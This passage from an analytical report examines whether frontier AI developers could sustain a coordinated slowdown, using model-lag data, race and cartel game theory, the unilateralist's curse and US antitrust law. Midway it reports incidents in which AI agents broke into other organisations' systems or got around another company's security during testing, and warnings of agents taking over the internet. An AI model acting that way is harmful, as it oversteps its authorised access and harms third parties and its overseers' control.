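The gap between closed and open-weight models is larger but harder to measure. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months, or 8 index points, between January and May 2026. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found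 a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

Chinese developers as a group have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI's index. A US government testing centre found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, a model eight months older, and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder reported that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap and that the centre probably had a political agenda.

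A gap can also change within weeks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis expected the release of the model's weights to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By early December, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). A pause planned around the October gap would have assumed a lead about a quarter the size of the one that existed six weeks later.

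All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos in April 2026 and released its first publicly available model of that class, Claude Fable 5, in June, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. The company therefore had that level of capability at least two months before the public did. For this reason, the true lag of open-weight models may exceed four months, as Tech Jacks Solutions noted in a summary of Epoch AI's work. Leads among the top American developers rarely last three months, so two hidden months are a large share of a lead, and rivals can't be sure who is ahead.

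### How long a pause would the leads cover?

A developer with a seven-month lead can pause for seven months before the follower catches up, if the follower advances at the leader's former speed. Whether that is long enough depends on how far behind safety research is. This safety deficit is the distance between the frontier and the safety threshold, measured in months of full-speed progress. If safety research advances at half of full speed (g = ½), a seven-month pause closes a deficit of 3.5 months. Nobody has measured g or the deficit for real AI systems, so the last column below is only an illustration.

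| Lead | Full pause it would cover | Safety deficit closed in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Top American model over the next | Up to about 3 months | Up to 1.5 months |
| Closed models over open-weight ones | 4 to 10 months | 2 to 5 months |
| American developers over Chinese ones | 4 to 14 months, average 7 | 2 to 7 months, average 3.5 |
| One developer's internal models over its released ones | About 2 months, in one case | 1 month |

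The last row shows how long a developer could stop training and still have a stronger model to release (about two months), not its lead over a rival. Its customers might not notice such a pause. At half speed, each lead would last twice as long, but if safety research also moved at half speed, the deficit wouldn't shrink.

A lag in months may be a poor guide to how fast a follower would close the gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that the lag measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the score of a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model scored 9 points higher still. How long the follower would take to gain those points depends on its own speed.

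Epoch AI's scores give a rough idea of that speed. Moonshot's models gained about 3.4 points between late January and late April 2026, and the Chinese company Z.ai's gained about 5.3 between late December and early April. At those rates, closing an 8-point gap would take five to seven months instead of four. The margins of error on the scores are as large as the gains, so this is weak evidence that a pause could last a little longer than the published lag suggests.

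Followers might also slow down once the leaders stop. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If followers depend on distillation, a pause would deprive them of new models to learn from. But Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's progress to its own design work, and 佘 argues that this claim is supported by the release of K3.1 Pro after American companies tightened their defences. If that is right, the leaders can't rely on a pause to slow their followers.

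The top American developers' leads over one another are too short for any of them to pause alone for long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Even that would use up most or all of the longest recent lead. If the top American developers paused together, none would lose ground to the others, and their lead over the Chinese developers would probably be long enough for a pause of several months. But an agreement among the leaders wouldn't stop the followers from closing in, and each month of the pause would use up a month of that lead.

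Whether the followers' catching up is a reason not to pause depends on what they do as they get closer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the arrangement relies on their catching up, because firms that are level can then pace together. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower that was too weak to gamble may become more reckless as it catches up. Leaders that expect followers to keep racing after drawing level also have a reason not to start the pause, like the leader that would get 0.340 from waiting and 0.345 from racing. A pause limited to the leaders would therefore be easier to begin if the followers had already agreed where they would stop.

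*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard, in return, agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Both sides can keep the deal out of self-interest, but if the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

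## What happens when developers see or accept risk differently?

Two developers with equally good models may still disagree about whether to slow down. One may think a catastrophe is less likely than the other does. Or they may agree about the danger but differ in how much they dislike risk, how impatient they are, or how bad they think a rival's victory would be. These differences call for different remedies, but outsiders can easily mistake one for another.

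### Four differences

Suppose two developers are evenly matched, and each values winning at 100, a safe win by its rival at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. If both hold back, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 70. If one speeds up alone, its chance of winning rises to 60%. Its expected payoff would then be 76 if speeding up were safe, but doing so adds some risk of catastrophe. The developer gains by speeding up only if it thinks the added risk is below 7.9%, the point at which its expected payoff falls back to 70. Developers with different preferences would have different break-even points.

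| Developer | Added risk below which it speeds up |
|---|---|
| As described | 7.9% |
| Averse to risk | 4.3% |
| Impatient | 12.5% |
| Values a rival's safe win at 10 | 14.1% |
| Values a rival's safe win at −50, worse than a catastrophe | 37.5% |

The risk-averse developer values each payoff at its square root, so 100 is worth 10 to it and 40 is worth 6.3. This shrinks the advantage of winning over a rival's safe win, while a catastrophe still leaves it with nothing. The impatient developer expects holding back to delay every payoff by a year, and it values a payoff 5% less for each year of delay.

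A developer with the original preferences speeds up if it thinks the added risk is 5%. A developer that thinks the risk is 12% also speeds up if it values a rival's win at only 10. Evidence of greater danger might stop the first developer from speeding up, but the second already believes in the danger and speeds up because it fears its rival. It is more likely to hold back if it is given a share in the rival's success, or proof that the rival is holding back too.

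Fear of a rival's victory plays a large part in American policy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In a January 2026 essay, according to Semafor, Dario Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

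### Why the most optimistic developer sets the pace

Suppose that developers have the original preferences and differ only in their beliefs. Their estimates of the added risk are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A developer with the average estimate would hold back, since 20% is well above the 7.9% threshold below which a developer would race. But one developer with an estimate below that threshold is enough to start a race, and the lowest estimate tends to fall as the number of developers grows.

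| Developers | Expected lowest estimate | Chance that at least one is below 7.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 21% |
| 3 | 12% | 30% |
| 5 | 8% | 45% |
| 10 | 5% | 70% |

Larger groups are more likely to include an unusually optimistic developer, even though their members are no more reckless by nature. Once that developer speeds up, the others may follow even if they think the risk is high. The spread of opinion also matters. If the standard deviation were 5 percentage points instead of 10, the expected lowest risk estimate among ten developers would be 12%.

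People who consider frontier AI too dangerous are less likely to start a company to build it, so frontier developers are not a random sample of informed people. This selection would make the calculation too hopeful, although some founders enter the field because they are worried. Huamani (2026) notes in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Anthropic has presented itself as the more safety-minded company since its founders left OpenAI.

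### The unilateralist's curse

The same problem arises among people who care only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each acts if it judges the action's overall value to be positive, but the judgments contain independent errors. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

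In their main example, the true value of acting is −1 and the errors in agents' estimates have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent wrongly acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. Releasing a model's weights fits this pattern closely, because a single release is enough and nobody can take it back. The decision to race fits less well, because developers also want to win and the danger may depend on how many of them race.

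The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone to take part. Any one agent can block a good plan because it underestimates the plan's value, just as a single permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If an agreement to slow down needs every developer's signature, the developer that sees the least danger can block it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy:

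- **Share information.** Agents can pool their data and reasoning before they decide. This may not produce agreement, and some information is itself dangerous to share.
- **Discount one's own optimism.** An agent's choice to act alone makes a difference only if all the others have decided against acting, so it should ask what their caution implies. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.
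- **Defer to a group decision.** Agents can follow existing laws or a majority vote even if they still disagree with the result. National law may only move the problem up a level, because the most optimistic country will then permit what the others forbid.

The second remedy is hard to use in a race that has already begun. If rivals hold back, a developer learns something about their beliefs, but if they race, they may be doing so only because they expect everyone else to. If the decision is put to a vote, limiting the ballot to those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought it was a bad idea, and some voters may intend to ignore the result.

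A group decision to pause research has worked at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines. The scientists could settle their disagreement about the danger because they weren't also competing for billions of dollars.

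*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the argument for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had let an imagined vote among his colleagues decide. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is weaker when a mistake could be irreversible and affect everyone.

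### When beliefs are correlated

The calculations so far assume that developers' errors are independent. They probably aren't, because developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and run many of the same tests. If half the variance in their estimates comes from these shared sources, the expected lowest estimate among ten developers rises from 5% to 9%. Under the same assumption, the chance that one of ten agents wrongly acts in the main example of the unilateralist's curse falls from 82% to about 54%.

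Adding developers does less harm when their beliefs about risk are correlated, but correlation doesn't make those beliefs more accurate. If ten developers rely on the same misleading test, they may all be too optimistic. A group vote wouldn't help, because it corrects individual errors but not shared ones. An outside evaluator that uses different methods would be more useful than another developer that uses the same methods.

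### Why caution can favour racing

Whether aversion to risk leads a developer to slow down depends on which risk it has in mind. In the stag hunt at the start of this report, with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing and 0 for holding back alone, a developer does better by holding back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too. Game theorists call an equilibrium of such a game *risk-dominant* if a player would favour it when the other is equally likely to race or hold back. Mutual racing is risk-dominant here, because a developer would then expect 2 from racing and only 1.5 from restraint.

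Suppose these payoffs are averages that include a 10% chance of a catastrophe, worth −7, whenever any developer races. A developer especially averse to being left behind might count being left behind as 1 worse than before. One especially averse to catastrophe might count a catastrophe as −21 instead of −7.

| Developer's attitude | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| No special aversion | 67% |
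| Averse to being left behind | 75% |
| Averse to catastrophe | 45% |
| Averse to both | 56% |

Aversion to catastrophe makes restraint risk-dominant, since the developer would hold back even if its rival were as likely to race as not. But the effect is limited because a developer that holds back alone is still exposed to the danger from its rival's racing. If the danger came only from its own racing, the confidence it needs that its rival will hold back would fall to 20%. Fear of being left behind has the opposite effect, and a developer with both fears again prefers to race when it has no idea what its rival will do.

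Economic theory on contests, in which players spend money or effort to improve their chance of a prize, gives similarly mixed results. In *Risk Aversion in Contests*, Skaperdas and Gan (1995) found that under limited liability, which caps what a loser can lose, the more risk-averse player always has the better chance of winning, because extra effort makes defeat less likely without making it worse. Without limited liability, a cautious player also has a reason to spend less, because the money is gone if it loses, and the overall effect can go either way. If players share the prize based on their effort, instead of one taking it all, risk aversion doesn't affect the outcome.

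Ireland (2004) found that total spending on winning falls as players become more risk-averse, but that the more cautious players in a mixed group may spend more than the others. In the laboratory, Schmidt, Shupp and Walker compared people's choices in three contests and found that no distribution of risk preferences could explain them if everyone played the standard equilibrium. They could explain the choices only by also allowing for mistakes. In an AI race experiment, Domingos and Han found that people's general attitude to risk did not predict how they played.

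Putting cautious people in charge of AI companies therefore might not slow the race. But effort in these contests only uses up a competitor's own resources, while in AI it may also endanger everyone. So the theory is a better guide to how much a cautious company would invest than to how many safety tests it would skip.

### What developers say about the danger

Few heads of AI companies have put a number on the chance of disaster. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Amodei, but gives no date for either. In August 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who does not run an AI company, said 10% to 20% and called all such figures a "wild guess." Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers disaster much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

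Amodei's warnings have become more urgent. In January 2026 he criticised "doomerism" but wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. By September, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), he was warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

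Some employees went further that month. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who wrote an influential paper with Amodei in 2016, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

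Company heads moved closer to agreement on what to do. Sam Altman of OpenAI said progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be." Musk endorsed Amodei's plan, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said its direction was correct. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that legal liability already gives each company a reason to train its models safely. Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that Chinese authorities also dismissed the fears at the time, and that supporters of open-weight models were much less keen on a slowdown.

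This is better evidence of agreement on policy than of agreement on risk. Altman and Hassabis could support pacing even if their estimates of the risk were quite different, and Zuckerberg's argument was about incentives, not the probability of catastrophe. The available estimates are also hard to compare, because some people count only extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

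Differences in time period also make disagreements look larger than they are. Hong (2026) reported in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies chips to many of the developers, said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over the decade, about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. That is still far from zero, but the gap is smaller than the two statements suggest.

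People also have reasons to distort what they say about risk. Huang suspects those who issue the warnings of ulterior motives, but Nvidia profits from faster development. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears in the press. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's own interests. Examples are Coxon's resignation and the public support from key staff still at Anthropic that Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

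### Would shared tests or an accident bring beliefs together?

Developers may not need to agree on the danger, as long as the most optimistic one becomes worried enough to hold back. Suppose one developer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% and another thinks it is 30%. Both then see a test result that is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, their estimates rise to 17% and 63%. The estimates are further apart than before, but the optimist's is now well above 7.9%, the level at which the developer in the first example would hold back. The same shift could carry a developer past one of the hazard thresholds in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

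A reassuring result of the same strength would cut the estimates to about 1% and 10%. Shared testing can therefore encourage racing as well as restraint, and it should encourage racing if the danger really is small. It works only if both sides trust the test. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which would let others check more than the results a company publishes.

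Musk has proposed that competitors review one another's new models for a week or two, because they understand the technology and have an incentive to keep each other honest. But competitors would also have an incentive to exaggerate problems to delay a rival's release. Hassabis's proposed standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, would avoid that conflict of interest, although it would probably depend on money from the industry it tested.

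Every developer can see a visible accident at once, and it is harder to dismiss than a test score. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, Altman told reporters that it was the first security breach to have a "visceral" effect, according to Axios. He later said that society might need time to harden itself against new capabilities. But his change of tone came amid rapid technical progress and growing pressure from staff, so the accident may not have been the main cause.

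Other developers had similar incidents but did not all reach the same conclusion. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and Meta reported in early August that one of its models had found ways around another company's security. In September Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, while Zuckerberg still wanted each company to manage its own pace. Some observers noted that people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so a confident developer can blame the test setup for an incident that a worried developer takes as a warning about the models.

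## What does the record of cartels say about restraint among AI firms?

Even developers that agree about the danger may each want to speed up while the others wait. Members of a price cartel have the same problem. Each earns more if all of them keep prices high, and more still if it alone undercuts the rest. Economists have studied for decades why cartel members keep or break their agreements. Price cartels are also illegal in the United States, and in September 2026 four customers accused leading AI companies of forming something similar.

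### How patient the members must be

Suppose N equal firms sell the same product and customers buy from whichever is cheapest. At the cartel price, the firms make a total profit of 100 per period, or 100/N each. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and makes almost 100 per period until the others respond. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit from then on.

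If d is the discount factor, keeping to the cartel price forever is worth (100/N)/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 100 if the others respond after one period, so keeping to the price is at least as good when d is at least 1 − 1/N. That threshold is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.80 for five. It rises because each extra firm reduces the share a member receives by keeping to the price, without changing the amount it can take by cheating.

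Firms often take longer than that to notice cheating. If detection takes L periods, a cheat earns 100 in each, for a present value of 100(1 − d^L)/(1 − d). Loyalty then pays only if d^L is at least 1 − 1/N. For five firms and a lag of four periods, the minimum d rises from 0.80 to about 0.95.

That condition is harder to meet if the firms expect their market to be short-lived. A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's has an annual discount factor of 0.9. If it also thinks there is a 50% chance each year that something unrelated to cheating will wipe out the business, the factor falls to 0.45.

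| Firms | Minimum d if rivals respond after one period | Longest lag at 0.9 a year | Longest lag at 0.45 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6.6 years | 10.4 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.8 years | 6.1 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.1 years | 3.4 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.0 year | 1.6 months |

In a settled industry, even ten firms could sustain a cartel if cheating took a year to detect. AI developers that expect their industry to look completely different in two years are closer to the last column. With a two-month detection lag, like the one between Claude Mythos and its public counterpart, three or five developers could sustain restraint, but ten could not.

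### When one defection settles the race

When a cartel member cheats, the others still have their factories and can retaliate. But an AI developer that speeds up might gain a lead that its rivals never close. Let q be the probability that defecting gives a developer such a lead, and with it 100 a period for ever. Otherwise, the rivals respond after one period, as before. The minimum d is now (1 − 1/N)/(1 − q).

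With q at 10%, the minimum is 0.56 for two firms, 0.74 for three and 0.89 for five. For ten firms it is 1, which no firm that discounts the future can reach. In general, the threat of retaliation can't sustain restraint once q reaches 1/N, however patient the firms are. That limit is a 50% chance of winning outright by cheating when there are two developers, and a 20% chance when there are five.

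Nobody knows what q is for AI. Recent leads have been short, and rivals could copy or steal a winner's models, which suggests that q is low. But developers act on what they believe q to be, and a company whose leaders expect AI to start improving itself soon may think a short lead is worth far more than past leads have been.

### Catching a secret cheat

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated collusion mainly as a problem of policing. Firms seldom see the prices their rivals actually charge, so they watch for customers leaving. Customers also leave for innocent reasons, so some cheating goes unnoticed, and a firm can get away with more of it when it has more rivals. If each firm can lose 2% of its sales without becoming suspicious, a cheating firm with one rival of equal size can raise its own sales by 2% unnoticed, while one with nine such rivals can take 2% from each and raise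 its sales by 18%. Stigler thought cheating was easiest to detect where officials open sealed bids in public, because every firm then learns what the others offered.

AI developers have much less evidence of what their rivals are doing than cartel members do. A developer that trains a stronger model in secret takes no customers from its rivals until it releases the model. Rivals can look for large chip orders, new power contracts or changes in hiring, but a data centre that trains the next model looks much like one that serves customers.

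Some cartels paid an outsider to check that members were complying. According to the European Commission, makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to produce plastics, ran a cartel from 1971 to 1999 with the help of a Swiss consultancy, AC-Treuhand, which collected and audited their sales figures. *The Great Lightbulb Conspiracy* (Krajewski, 2014) describes an even closer parallel to restraint among AI firms, a cartel whose members held back their technology. Philips, Osram and other manufacturers agreed in the 1920s that household bulbs should burn for only 1,000 hours. They sent samples to a central laboratory and paid fines for bulbs that lasted too long. The average life of their bulbs fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to about 1,200 in 1933–34.

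Both cases suggest that independent checks can support an agreement for many years. A laboratory could test a finished bulb, and auditors could compare sales figures with invoices, but inspectors of AI developers would also have to see models in training.

### Members of unequal size

*Capacity constraints, mergers and collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2002) studies price-setting firms that can each serve only a limited number of customers. Suppose there are 100 customers, each willing to pay up to 1, and production costs nothing. Cartel members share the customers in proportion to their capacity. A member that cheats sells as much as it can. The others then retaliate by doing the same, which leaves the cheat only the customers they can't serve.

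| Capacities of three firms | Largest firm's profit in the cartel | When it cheats | During retaliation | Minimum d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | 33 | 40 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 80, 20, 20 | 67 | 80 | 60 | 0.67 |

The minimum d equals the largest firm's share of total capacity, as long as the smaller firms couldn't serve the whole market by themselves. Total capacity is the same in all three rows, so d differs only because capacity is divided more or less unequally. A firm with a capacity of 80 has little to fear from two rivals that can serve only 40 customers between them.

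If computing power plays the same role among AI developers as production capacity does in a cartel, the developer with the most chips would be the hardest to hold to an agreement. It could speed up development knowing that its rivals lacked the chips to take most of its customers. The prospect of a new race might still deter it if the rivals' faster progress endangered everyone.

### Groups of two to five in the laboratory

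In Huck, Normann and Oechssler's *Two are few and four are many* (2004), groups of two, three, four or five people acted as firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce, without talking to one another. They could raise the price for everyone by holding production down, and some pairs did. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as in the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Groups of four and five never colluded, and some produced so much that they competed away most of their profit.

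For firms that choose quantities and face demand that falls steadily as price rises, the standard formula puts the minimum d for collusion at 0.53 with two firms and 0.64 with five. That increase is too small for patience alone to explain why collusion vanished so quickly as the number of firms grew. Players also have to work out what the others intend, which gets harder with each extra player. The minimum-effort experiments showed a similar drop in cooperation between two players and three, even though players had no temptation to cheat.

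Firms collude more successfully when they can communicate. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) let some groups of two, four, six or eight price-setting firms exchange messages. Communication raised profits at every group size, and medium-sized groups benefited most. Groups that had exchanged messages kept colluding after the experimenters stopped the messages. Three to five AI developers may therefore be much better at sustaining mutual restraint if they can discuss their plans, but US antitrust law makes such discussions risky.

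### How long real cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed studies of real cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and found that they lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, while others lasted between five and ten years and a few survived for decades. The effect of the number of members was less clear than in the laboratory. Most of the cartels that American prosecutors caught had few members, but some large ones lasted with a trade association organising them.

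An agreement that lasted five years, as long as the average cartel, would more than cover the pauses of a few months that some developers have discussed. But an agreement covering all 69 months of the slower takeoff period in Gan's model would have to last almost a year longer.

Levenstein and Suslow found that disputes over the terms of the agreement affected nearly every cartel in their case studies and ended about a quarter of the episodes, far more than secret cheating did. The other main difficulties were new competitors and changes in the market, both of which are severe in AI. An agreement that fixed each developer's speed in advance would soon be out of date, so its members would need a way to revise it without renegotiating the whole agreement.

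In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow compared international cartels that authorities had convicted. Cartels that planned how to compensate members when sales strayed from the agreed shares were less likely to break up. In some chemical cartels, for example, a member that had sold too much bought product from one that had sold too little. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse without intervention by the authorities. Troubled cartels may have had more occasion to retaliate, so this does not prove that retaliation caused the collapses. Still, it suggests that AI developers should plan a milder response to violations than a return to racing. A developer that exceeded an agreed limit on computing power for training could use that much less in the next quarter, or wait longer before its next release.

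These studies mostly cover cartels that left records or were caught, so the most discreet ones may be missing. Nearly all modern cartels also had to operate in secret. A lawful agreement could use written contracts, inspectors and courts, so it might last longer.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Customers gain when a price cartel collapses, because its purpose is to take money from them. A pacing agreement's stated purpose is to reduce a hazard to customers and developers alike, which changes the incentive to cheat as well as the moral case. Suppose a defection carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that ends all profits before the defector earns anything. The expected profit from cheating then falls from 100 to 80, and the minimum discount factor d needed to sustain the agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.375 for two firms and from 0.80 to 0.75 for five. A shared hazard thus makes restraint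 easier to sustain than a price cartel with the same number of members, although this effect shrinks as the number of members grows.

Restraint among AI labs would also affect customers differently than a cartel does. In Gan's model, computing power that labs withdraw from capability research goes to customers. Three racing labs leave customers 45% of computing power, compared with almost 95% under a common rule. Under the rule, customers would get far more service from existing models but wait longer for better ones. However, the rule serves the labs' joint interest. It ignores what customers would gain from faster progress and what people outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe, so the speed the labs chose together could be too slow for customers or too fast for the public.

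Developers could also want to agree to slow down for commercial reasons. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and a company that knew its rivals were slowing down could spend less without falling behind. Such an agreement might therefore be profitable even if AI posed no danger, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is meant to improve safety or save money.

In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The three had discussed this at technical meetings for more than five years. Daimler, which reported the cartel, was not fined. The German case is evidence that a few rivals can hold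 back a technology together for years, even though research is hard to observe. But in both cases the technology they allegedly held back would have protected the public, which is one reason competition authorities distrust engineers who agree to go slowly.

### What American law distinguishes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The same delay by AI firms can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on how it came about.

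| What happens | How the law is likely to treat it |
|---|---|
| One developer delays its model on its own initiative | Section 1 doesn't apply, because there is no agreement |
| Developers adopt common methods for testing models | Courts usually apply the rule of reason |
| Developers agree on how fast to improve their models | Opponents can call it a limit on output, which courts may condemn outright |
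| A law requires every developer to wait | Each developer is obeying the law, so no private agreement is needed |

A common safety standard is hard to distinguish from an agreement on the pace of development. If developers adopt a safety test that none of them can pass for six months, they have in effect agreed to a six-month pause. A court would probably ask who wrote the test, whether the danger justified its requirements, and whether a developer that passed early could proceed without waiting for the others.

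Safety benefits may not be enough to defend an agreement among AI developers against an antitrust challenge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding competitively on the ground that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this ruling might prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. Developers might then have to show that an agreement benefits competition, for instance because customers buy more from an industry they trust.

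### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They claim that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. The alleged harm is that subscribers get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, want an injunction and three times their damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

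This case relies on public statements and press reports, whereas cartel cases usually depend on leaked messages or a member that confesses. Amodei had written that some safety discussions between companies would need a narrow waiver from the government. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, later confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." Stan explains that it also treats Amodei's concern about the law as proof that the companies knew the risk. That reasoning could discourage other companies from asking for permission.

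The plaintiffs object to companies deciding among themselves how to handle safety concerns. They don't argue that the concerns are fake, and they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The plaintiffs have yet to prove any of this. Complaints of this kind usually face a motion to dismiss first. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, because rivals may behave alike for independent reasons. Lehane's confirmation helps the plaintiffs on that point, but the companies could have talked about safety without agreeing on speed. Harm may be harder to show. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continued to overtake one another with new models that autumn, so either they had made no firm agreement to slow down or they weren't keeping it. In either case, it is unclear what their subscribers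 lost.

Even a weak lawsuit gives developers a reason, besides commercial advantage, to stay out of talks about pacing. Those that join risk years of litigation, and American law can make each member of a conspiracy liable for the damage that all of them caused. Meta, whose chief executive opposed a coordinated slowdown, is not among the defendants.

### Asking the government for clearance

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" means using the rules to keep competitors out. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to a defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Senator Josh Hawley, however, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful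 companies collaborate outside antitrust law. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Most experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel itself, so the answers show only what some informed people think.

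The existing procedures differ in how much protection they offer:

- **Business review letters.** A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured this route, and the Federal Trade Commission offers similar advisory opinions. But a favourable letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.
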